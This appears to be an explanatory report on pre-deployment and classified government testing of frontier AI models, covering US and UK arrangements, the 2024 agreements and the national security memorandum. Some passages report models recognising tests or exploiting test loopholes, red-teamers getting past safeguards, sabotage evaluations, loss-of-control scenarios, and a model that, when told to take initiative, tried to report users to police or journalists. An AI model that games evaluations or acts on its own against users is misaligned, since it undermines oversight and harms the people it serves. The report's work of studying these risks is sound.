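# Pre-Deployment and Classified Government Access to Frontier AI Models

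## What is early government access to a frontier model?

Early government access to a frontier model is an arrangement in which an AI company lets a government body examine or use its newest model before the public can. Officials may want to know whether the model could help an attacker break into a power company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon. They may want time to fix software flaws before a model that is good at finding them is released. Or they may want their own staff to use the model. The term covers all of these purposes, and someone who supports one may object to another.

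### The vocabulary

A model is a computer program that has learned its abilities from data, unlike older software, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. What it has learned is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without the company's permission.

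A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, summarize a contract and answer a chemistry question, unlike a program that only plays chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the loose description "particularly capable" AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than one year behind the best. Under either definition, a model stops being frontier as its rivals improve, so a government that wants continued access to frontier models has to keep requesting new ones.

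A company *deploys* a system when it puts it to use, either externally for customers or internally among its own staff. It *releases* a model when it makes it available to others. In a closed release, people send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. In an open-weight release, they can download the weights, and the company cannot take the model back afterward. Outsiders can see little of the *internal deployment* of unreleased models, a gap in knowledge that Bengio and colleagues single out. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer might keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. Government checks conducted only at release would miss those systems.

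An *evaluation* is any systematic assessment of a model's abilities, weaknesses or likely effects. For example, evaluators might give a model fifty pieces of flawed software and count the flaws it finds. *Red-teaming* is adversarial evaluation, in which people deliberately look for ways the model can go wrong. A red team might spend a week trying to get past the model's *safeguards* so that it writes a computer virus. Some safeguards are trained into the model, chiefly refusing dangerous requests. Others are separate filters that scan requests and answers and block the harmful ones.

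*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes methods for avoiding underestimates, from careful prompting to giving the model outside tools. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused, or that the testers prompted it badly. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, or exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed. Much of the dispute over how deep a government's access should go is about how to determine why a model scored low.

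### Five points on which arrangements differ

**Who receives the model.** In the United States, the main civilian recipient is a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). By October 2026, its web page called it NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025. Its mission is to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects secret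 government networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, looks after the US nuclear stockpile, so its staff can recognize dangerous answers about weapon design.

It matters which government body gets access. A standards agency mainly needs to measure a model's hacking skill, while an intelligence agency could also use it, since breaking into foreign networks is part of its job. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the NSA director decide which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), highlights that an intelligence agency makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Foreign governments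 may also get access. When the American developer Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, UK AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

A government can get access to a model during training, before the company's staff begin to use it, before release, or only after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that the institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered major new models before and after public release. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* reports that UK AISI tests models before and after deployment. Neither description specifies whether testers get access before the company's own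 engineers start relying on the model.

The length of access matters about as much as its timing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing group, had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can rerun existing tests but have little time to design new ones or investigate an unexpected result. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model during testing and release a different version from the one tested.

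Government access to a frontier model varies in depth. At the shallowest level, testers send requests and read answers as any customer would, and the filters that protect the public also hide the upper limit of the model's ability. A *reduced-safeguard model*, whose refusals and filters the developer has weakened or removed, avoids this problem, although testers still only send requests and read answers. *Fine-tuning*, or training the model further on data the testers choose, can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also imitates what a hostile group could do with a stolen or downloaded copy. At the deepest level, testers study the model's activations, which are the signals passing through the network as it computes, and its gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to produce a different answer. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover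 behavior that testers would miss entirely if they looked only at requests and answers. They also want testers to have documents, such as an account of the hazardous material in the training data and the company's own test results.

Such access creates risks for the developer. A tester with detailed numerical outputs can sometimes work out a model's size and design, and notes on which tricks defeat the filters would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think that known precautions can probably contain these risks, for instance a controlled interface through which testers examine the internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. "Access to the weights" can therefore mean either examining them under supervision or holding a copy, and a government that holds a copy has the technical means to keep running the model after the tests end. The standard labels for depth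 of access (black-box, gray-box and white-box, from shallow to deep) are not applied consistently either. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's written-out reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as gray-box.

Governments seek early access for three purposes, of which they mention testing most often. The second is defense. Under the June 2026 order, officials and developers together pick "trusted partners", organizations that receive a covered model before general release so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The third is the government's own work. Three days after the order, President Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, directing security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial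 Intelligence*, 2026). An agency that can test a model's ability to break into computers could also use the model to break into them. No technical barrier prevents this, only the terms of the arrangement. The order says there must be appropriate requirements on "use", among other matters, but does not specify them.

Both the American and the British arrangements are formally voluntary. The June 2026 order states that its model-access section must not be read as creating a mandatory license or permit for new models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament on July 8, 2026 that legislation could eventually play a part. He also said that UK AISI already gets recent core models before deployment from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The weakness of a voluntary scheme, as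 the Congressional Research Service points out, is that a major developer can decline. A less clear-cut case is *de facto licensing*, in which no law requires the government's consent but a developer cannot in practice release a model without it.

### What "classified" can mean

News reports use the term "classified testing" for more than one arrangement. Sometimes only the setting is secret. Staff with security clearances run the tests in a building or on a network approved for classified information, but the questions may be ordinary. Such a network normally has no link to the public internet, so the testers cannot reach the company's servers, and someone has to install the model on it.

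In other cases the content of the test is secret. A good question about nuclear weapon design, or its marking scheme, could reveal which step is hard. The company may then learn that its model did badly, or well enough to cause concern, without learning what the questions covered.

The threshold at which a model becomes "covered" can also be secret. Under the June 2026 order, agencies set it through a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of standard tests. They may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but a company that does not know the threshold has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

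Test results can also be secret. Testers might use a public set of problems, discover that a model can break a widely used piece of hospital software, and justifiably withhold that finding until the software is fixed. Outsiders then see whether the model is released but cannot check why.

Installing a model on a secret network for the government's own work is different from giving the government early access to test it. Analysts might use the installed model to translate intercepted messages or sift reports. The government is then a customer, and the installation need not involve any testing. *Classified access* properly refers to testing whose setting, content, threshold or results are secret. An announcement that a model "is running on classified systems" is not evidence that anyone has examined its safety.

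In the United States, CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, according to NIST, and coordinates with the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and further tests.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose that in January an American company finishes the first and largest stage of training a model named Larkspur. The company, model, dates and scores are all imaginary. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but little training in following or refusing instructions. During pre-training, the engineers saved snapshots of the model, called *checkpoints*. A government with access to these could measure how the model's skill at finding software flaws rises from one checkpoint to the next, which would give it an early, rough estimate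 of how skilled the finished model may be. The estimate would probably be too low, because later training and added tools raise performance. The model's weights are already worth stealing at this point, and government security specialists could learn how well the company protects them.

In February and March the company trains Larkspur to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests, and it keeps a variant without the refusals. Government testers who receive that variant can measure what Larkspur can do. They give it 50 vulnerable programs and it breaks into 18. When they add a debugger and allow ten attempts at each program, it breaks into 31. If they had stopped at the first result, they would have reported a much less dangerous model. The company can now ask whether Larkspur counts as a covered frontier model, because the June 2026 order lets developers ask during development.

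In April the company's engineers start using Larkspur to write code, including code for its successor, and the model gains access to the company's own systems. A government that gets access just before this step can study how the model behaves when it has a chance to do damage, as distinct from what it is capable of doing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested this behavior in four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It placed the models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed instances of them sabotaging safety research. This result is reassuring to the extent that models behave the same way in tests as they do at work.

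By May, Larkspur has its filters and a chat window, and the company plans a public release in July. Government red-teamers attack the version that customers will get. After a week of trying to trick it, they get its help with 2 of the 50 programs, compared with 31 for the variant without refusals. The comparison shows that the safeguards, rather than a lack of skill, keep the public from using Larkspur as a capable hacking tool. The company still has time to fix the two failures before release. If the NSA director has designated Larkspur as a covered model and the company has chosen to take part, the government may get access up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

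In June a few partners receive Larkspur, say an electricity company and the maker of a popular web browser. They use it to look for flaws in their own software and fix the ones it finds. If they report back, officials learn which real systems were exposed. An agency that wants Larkspur for its analysts could install it on a secret network in the same month, under a contract unrelated to the tests. The agency would learn how useful the model is, and perhaps little else.

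The company releases Larkspur to the public in July. Testers can keep testing, now with evidence from actual misuse, but what they can achieve depends on the kind of release. If Larkspur runs on the company's servers, the company can tighten its filters when testers find a new way around them. If the company has published the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the finding serves mainly to warn potential victims. In September the company updates the model. Brundage and colleagues caution that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. Unless the testers test Larkspur again, their May results describe a version that customers no longer use.

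## Why do so many national-security reports recommend it?

Anyone who recommends early access has to explain why testers need a model like Larkspur in May, while the company is still preparing it, rather than in July, when anyone can open an account. The fullest explanation is in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It starts from the observation that private companies build frontier models and employ most of the people who understand them. Federal officials therefore don't automatically know what the newest models can do.

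### The case for a first look

The reports mainly argue that once a frontier model shows an ability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models reliably show it soon afterward. Officials who test the leading model therefore learn what a much wider group, including criminals, will probably be able to do before long. They need this warning because many of the best responses lie outside AI and take time to build up. For example, if a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the useful response may be stricter customer checks at the firms that sell synthetic DNA, which those firms could not introduce immediately. Egan and colleagues add that thoroughly assessing some dangers, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons, requires government expertise and classified data, so companies cannot do all the testing themselves.

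They want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risk and to receive $59.2 million a year for it. They also want the White House science office to plan for mandatory information sharing and testing before deployment, in case voluntary cooperation breaks down.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* makes the same forecast about nations: because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but that clause sets no date, so testing a model after its release would satisfy it. The October 2024 memorandum was more explicit about timing. It told the Commerce Department to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before deployment, in a passage quoted in Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set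 Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*.

Some better-known authors describe the dangers at length and say less about access. Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its forthcoming model could do the work of a million top programmers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) advised officials to understand the technology, experiment with it and prepare plans for surprises. He did not ask for access to models before release, though it is hard to see how officials could prepare for a model that none of them had seen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come closer to recommending access. They criticize people who oppose all government requirements on AI companies, even tests for weapon-related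 abilities, and call that position "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security.

### The no-regret argument

Many of these authors also argue that governments should act before anyone knows how AI will develop. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that a Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office. It describes five paths AI could take to 2030, from a stall to systems more capable than all of humanity combined, and recommends preparing for the whole range. Planners who do this look for measures that would help on every path. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a 2026 RAND report, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to human-level AI "regardless of the course it takes".

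A *no-regret recommendation* is a measure whose benefits exceed its costs in every scenario under consideration. Such recommendations are attractive because nobody has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who expects AI progress to stop next year and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can both support the same measure.

The test is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't compare the measure with other uses of the same staff and money. Hiring fifty model testers may pass, but so may hiring fifty people to fix water companies' software, which may do more good. The result also depends on who chose the scenarios.

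Early access requires little public money. The $59.2 million that Egan and colleagues want for CAISI is about 0.05% of the $109.1 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2024. Delay may cost more, because a developer that is ready to release loses income for every week it waits, although it loses little if the government tests during the company's own final checks. The state and the companies may also come to depend on each other, a drawback that is harder to measure.

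The benefits could be warning, time to prepare defenses, knowledge for later rules, or leverage, meaning officials' ability to get a company to change something. Leverage should be greatest before release because, as Egan and colleagues point out, restricting a system becomes technically, economically and politically harder once it is in use. The entries in the table are judgments, and the reasons for them follow it.

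| Scenario | Warning | Time to prepare defenses | Knowledge for later rules | Leverage over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Little, as each model resembles the last | A few weeks, with few new threats to prepare for | Much, as rule-makers can keep up with the tests | Little, as tests seldom give officials a reason to demand changes |
| Fast progress | Much, as cheaper models soon gain the same abilities | A few weeks more than a test on release day would give | Some, but models change before rules take effect | Much, if officials can delay a release or attach conditions |
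| A rival state ahead | Little about the rival's models | Little, as the rival gives no notice | Some, as the same tests work on models the rival releases | Some over domestic companies, none over the rival's |
| Loss of control of a model | Much before internal use, almost none at release | Little, once the model has spread | Some, on how models behave when they have real access | Much, but only with the power to stop training or internal use |

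If AI progress is slow, testers could wait a month and still learn most of what they would learn before release. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a stall unlikely, but they expect that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform economies as companies adopt it. Test results would therefore be useful to people writing safety standards, who would have time to repeat the tests. Early access is worthwhile in this scenario mainly because it requires few resources.

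The argument is strongest when progress is fast, but even then some of the benefits credited to early access come from testing at any date. If cheaper models catch up with the leader in eight months and testers get the leader four weeks before release, a government that began testing on release day would have eight months' notice, and early access would extend that to almost nine. The extra weeks matter most when release itself is dangerous, because the company is publishing the weights or because customers could use the model to attack software the same day. They also matter when early testers receive a model with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers never get.

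Four weeks also help some defenders much more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast Google's Chrome browser, which is updated frequently, with the software behind power grids and water systems, where flaws can stay open for years or decades. The operator may be unable to stop the system for repairs, or the supplier may have gone out of business. Federal rules are also slow to make, typically taking two to three years from proposal to final form, according to Egan and colleagues. They report that the length of software task that models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the Action Plan it commissioned.

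The White House plan bases the forecast argument on the American lead, so the argument fails if a rival state pulls ahead. To compare the best American model with the rival's, officials would then need spies or a public release by the rival. They could still reuse their tests on the rival's model. In September 2025, according to Egan and colleagues, CAISI compared leading American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and found DeepSeek's more expensive and easier to attack in certain ways.

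Others would use diplomacy to address the rival-state problem. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a follow-up called Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms-control deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier development so that neither had to fear the other racing ahead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI companies to be more transparent. Under such a plan, officials would need to see far more than finished models.

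Loss of control is the scenario in which timing matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about fully autonomous AI research. They imagine a company running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and using them to design its successors. They add that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of this process without risking disaster. The danger begins when the company starts the copies, possibly long before it plans to release anything, so testers who arrive shortly before a public release would be too late.

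### When the warning comes too late, or nobody can use it

This problem can arise even if a company doesn't automate its research. *Scaling Securely*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before public release. A government that first saw Larkspur in May would have missed the model's first month of use inside the company.

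Early access also fails if the government cannot do the testing. Egan and colleagues report that CAISI received only $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025, while its British counterpart was due to receive $88 million for fiscal 2026. The highest-paid job in NIST's 2025 AI evaluation budget paid $164,000, while in November 2025 OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its evaluation team. An understaffed agency with a month's early access may do little more than rerun the company's tests, and its approval could reassure people more than it should.

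War games at RAND showed the same shortage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times with different players acting as the president's top security advisers. The players first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, then learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it. They asked for a way to analyze AI models quickly, and many pointed out that the people able to do it work mainly in private companies. Some thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. With regular early testing, officials and company engineers would at least know each other before such a crisis.

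CAISI also cannot issue regulations, although its findings could prompt other agencies to do so, according to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. If CAISI's testers learned in May that Larkspur could break into hospital systems, they could tell the company and the White House, but would then depend on others to act. Egan and colleagues concede that "awareness alone is not enough", and they fault the Action Plan for lacking a way to change policy quickly when a model crosses a critical threshold. They propose writing the plans beforehand, with a list of the legal powers available for each kind of danger.

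### Where the recommendations part ways

Egan and colleagues want a civilian body in charge, partly because companies share information voluntarily and CAISI has built good relations with them. A hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) similarly describes CAISI as industry's main contact in government. The June 2026 order moved some of this authority to the NSA director, and the Treasury helps lead both the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework for sharing models before release, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. An intelligence agency has the advantage if testers mostly lack secret knowledge of how real attacks work, but a civilian agency with no use of its own for a hacking tool is the better choice if they mostly lack the companies' trust.

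The reports also differ on whether cooperation should be mandatory. The White House plan refers to partnership. Egan and colleagues would keep cooperation voluntary for now, but they doubt the voluntary arrangement will last, because candor can hurt a company. Anthropic, for example, was criticized for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when told to take initiative, often tried to report serious wrongdoing by users to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behavior in several rival models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on weapons-related assessments, for fear of liability and regulation.

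If officials wanted to compel disclosure, they might turn to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry when national defense requires it. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report on their models. Critics objected that this stretched the law. President Trump ended the practice in January 2025. The law lapsed that September, and Congress had not renewed it by November 1, 2025.

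Proposals to compel cooperation from AI developers date back to at least February 2024, when the consulting firm Gladstone AI completed an action plan for review by the State Department. The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), recommends starting with interim safeguards and using the time gained to build government expertise. It then recommends a legal regime under a new regulatory agency, according to the summary in Claims Journal (2024). A regulator with legal powers would not depend on developers' invitations, but a new agency is hard to call a no-regret measure if AI progress stalls.

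The proposals differ on timing, ranging from just before release to before training starts. Egan and colleagues concentrate on tests before deployment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go furthest, proposing that scientists help set capability thresholds and that developers need authorization before building a system that exceeds them. Between these positions, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could tell the government about models they use internally in exchange for energy supplies and better security. That would cover the weeks of internal use that a pre-release test misses, but officials would be trading favors with the companies they are supposed to check.

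Even people who share the no-regret approach can prefer openness to private access for officials. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, generally favors disclosing results to the public and reserves government-only disclosure for particularly sensitive information. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduces a memo that calls for independent assessment alongside the June 2026 order's classified process, and for published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

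### How much does the agreement prove?

Ten reports that make the same recommendation provide strong support for it only if their authors reached it separately. By a standard statistical formula, n estimates whose errors have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, ten reports would carry about as much information as 10 / 5.5, or fewer than two, independent ones.

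These authors are linked by citations and funding. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite Hendrycks and colleagues, the two Harrises, RAND and the *AI 2027* scenario. Egan and colleagues build on the Action Plan. The charity Founders Pledge paid for the CNAS report and helped fund RAND's war games. Both organizations say they control their own conclusions, and nothing suggests otherwise, but a funder may well choose authors who already worry about the same things.

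The reports' shared assumptions matter more than their shared funding. Most of the case for early government access depends on abilities spreading from the leading model to cheaper ones, on tests revealing those abilities, and on officials acting on the results. The second assumption looks less reliable now that models more often detect when they are being tested. If it is wrong, all the recommendations are weaker, however many reports make them.

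In the RAND exercises, the organizers chose the scenario, a rogue-AI attack. The players' wish for fast model analysis therefore shows what informed people would want in that crisis. It doesn't show how likely the crisis is or whether early access would have prevented it.

Support counts for more when it comes from organizations with different starting points. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, agrees in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* that federal officials should stay at the forefront of evaluating frontier models. OpenAI, which would have to open its own models to inspection, accepts in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that "effective governance requires visibility". Neither statement establishes when the government should get access to a model. R Street was endorsing the Action Plan's approach, which a government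 could follow in full without seeing any model before its release.

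## What did the 2024 agreements and memorandum set up?

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would let it examine major new models before their public release. Eight weeks later, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the institute a formal role in the government's dealings with AI developers. Neither step required companies to hand over models. President Trump has since replaced the memorandum, but the agreements continued in renegotiated form.

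### From promises to access

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their AI systems before release and let independent experts do part of the testing. The companies could choose the experts themselves. By August 2024, 16 companies had accepted the White House's voluntary commitments, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology.

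Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a general declaration about the dangers of AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. A smaller group of governments and the leading companies then backed a statement that governments should help test models before and after deployment, particularly for national-security harms. The statement set out no procedure for this, but Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the summit.

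The only binding duty from this period came from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of their red-team tests. That threshold was higher than outside estimates for any model then on sale. Officials received only the company's own account and had no right to run the model, so they could not check the test results.

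In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to work together on testing, which they could begin immediately, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, gave the British institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it that June, and the British institute shared its results with the American one under the agreement.

Under the 2023 pledge, the maker of Larkspur, the imaginary model from the first section, would have hired some outside testers. Under Order 14110, it would have sent the government a report on what they found. Under an agreement like those of August 2024, government scientists would have tested Larkspur themselves.

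### The August 2024 memoranda

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. NIST, the institute's parent agency, called the agreements the first of their kind. They provided for access to models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring models' capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. A company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of their own model, which complements the government's expertise in weapons.

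The institute also planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. A developer could therefore get feedback from two governments during the same round of testing. This makes better use of scarce expertise, although institutes that share methods may also miss the same problems.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding", meaning they recorded what the parties intended to do without obliging them to do it. If OpenAI had released a model without showing it to the institute, the institute could have complained, but it could not have fined the company or stopped the release. It relied on the companies wanting to keep a public promise and perhaps to avoid stricter rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and wrote that it was important for this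 testing to happen at the national level. In the same week, California's legislature passed a bill imposing safety duties on frontier developers, which OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. A working federal arrangement, even a voluntary one, may have helped companies argue that states should not regulate AI themselves.

Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the full texts. So outsiders don't know how many days of access the companies promised, whether they agreed to supply versions with reduced safeguards, whether a company could veto the publication of a finding, or what counted as a "major" new model. In practice the term covered at least some upgrades, since the institute tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn even though Anthropic had kept the old name.

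### Section 3.3 of the October 2024 memorandum

The August agreements bound the institute to two companies and barely covered the rest of the government. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which Order 14110 had required, addressed the government's side. It was signed on October 24 and runs to nearly 40 pages, according to *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Much of it concerns the government's own use of AI. Section 3.3 contains the rules on testing.

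Clause (c) made the Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, the government's primary point of contact with private developers for testing before and after release. Without this, a company might get separate requests from the NSA, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security, each with its own forms and lawyers. Commerce also had to build an "enduring capability" to lead unclassified testing before deployment, which implies permanent staff and tools.

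The risks named in the clause are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", roughly a model's ability to pursue a task without human direction. Testers were also to consider, "as appropriate", discrimination and risks to privacy and free expression. The Energy Department was responsible for nuclear risk, and other agencies were to develop classified tests in their own fields. The clause describes both the classified and the unclassified tests as voluntary.

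Clause (d) left other agencies free to evaluate AI systems before release when deciding whether to buy them. The agency that wanted to use a model for national security, rather than the institute, was responsible for judging whether it was suitable. Commerce was therefore the primary contact for safety testing, but other parts of the government might also ask for an unreleased model. A company trying to sell a model to the Air Force could have one set of officials testing it for safety and another evaluating it for purchase.

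Clause (e) required the institute, within 180 days, to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". Under a literal reading, the institute could have met this target by asking two companies, even if both refused, because it had to pursue the tests but could not compel them. However, the August memoranda already covered two of the leading developers, so refusal was unlikely and two models was a low target.

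The tests had to examine whether a model could help with offensive hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these abilities. The last item addresses the fear of AI research that runs without people. But clause (e) refers only to testing before "public deployment or release", so the tests could come after months of internal use.

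The institute was to share its feedback, including any appropriate fixes to make before deployment, with the president's national security adviser and the developer. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer. The clause gave nobody the power to delay a release, so the company could still decide to release the model after such a finding.

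The same clause required guidance for developers on testing and managing risks, and benchmarks or other methods for measuring general abilities such as mathematics and programming. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on the test results, whether any fixes had worked, and whether the testing methods were good enough. Having to assess its own methods gave the institute a reason to admit when a test was weak, but the clause did not require it to publish the report.

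Clauses (f) and (g) cover classified testing. The NSA had to develop rapid classified tests of offensive cyber ability, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological risk. These clauses are in some respects more specific than clause (e). For instance, the Energy Department had to finish its first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of the model's arrival and include, where appropriate, versions that officials had fine-tuned to perform better. Clause (e) sets no such standard of depth for the institute's unclassified tests. For chemical and biological weapons, officials first had to write a roadmap for classified testing. It had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for a weapons program, since a rival might suspect that a government testing whether an AI can design a pathogen wants to make one.

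Any agency that tested AI systems had to share its results with the institute within 30 days of finishing, so the results could arrive after a model's release. If an agency had finished testing Larkspur three weeks before its launch and taken the full 30 days, it would have delivered its results after customers had started using the model.

The memorandum also had a classified annex, which the public text describes only as addressing sensitive national-security issues, including countering adversaries' use of AI. The annex may or may not have added to the rules on testing.

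The main dated tasks in section 3.3 that concern testing are listed below. The dates are calculated from October 24, 2024, and JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI* gives the same date for the 180-day tasks.

| Due | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of offensive cyber ability |
| February 21, 2025 | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk |
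| April 22, 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of at least two frontier models before release; issue guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| April 22, 2025 | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model |
| May 22, 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| July 21, 2025 | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Send the president their first annual reports |

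All of these dates fall after January 20, 2025, when Trump took office, so his officials would decide whether to keep to the schedule Biden's officials had written. Four days after the signing, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged the government to turn the memorandum into policy whatever the result of the coming election, and to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements.

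### What the institute did by April 2025

By the end of 2024, the institute had tested two models before their release. With UK AISI, it published a test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on October 22, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so on a strict reading only o1 counts toward the memorandum's target. The institute did the Sonnet test under the August agreement, before the memorandum required any testing.

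There is good evidence about how well section 3.3 worked for two models, but little about its other tasks. In January 2025 NIST issued a second draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of models, which covers some of what the institute had to give developers by April. The annual reports were for the president and his staff, so they could have been written without being published. The government appears never to have published a list of the tasks it completed on time.

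### What outlasted the change of government

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), he soon ordered senior officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI were harder to classify as regulation because both companies had signed them willingly.

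The national security memorandum stayed in effect longer than the order that had called for it. After the election, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day, but that national-security policy tends to change less between administrations than other policy does. He left it in place for more than 16 months. In June 2026, section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it.

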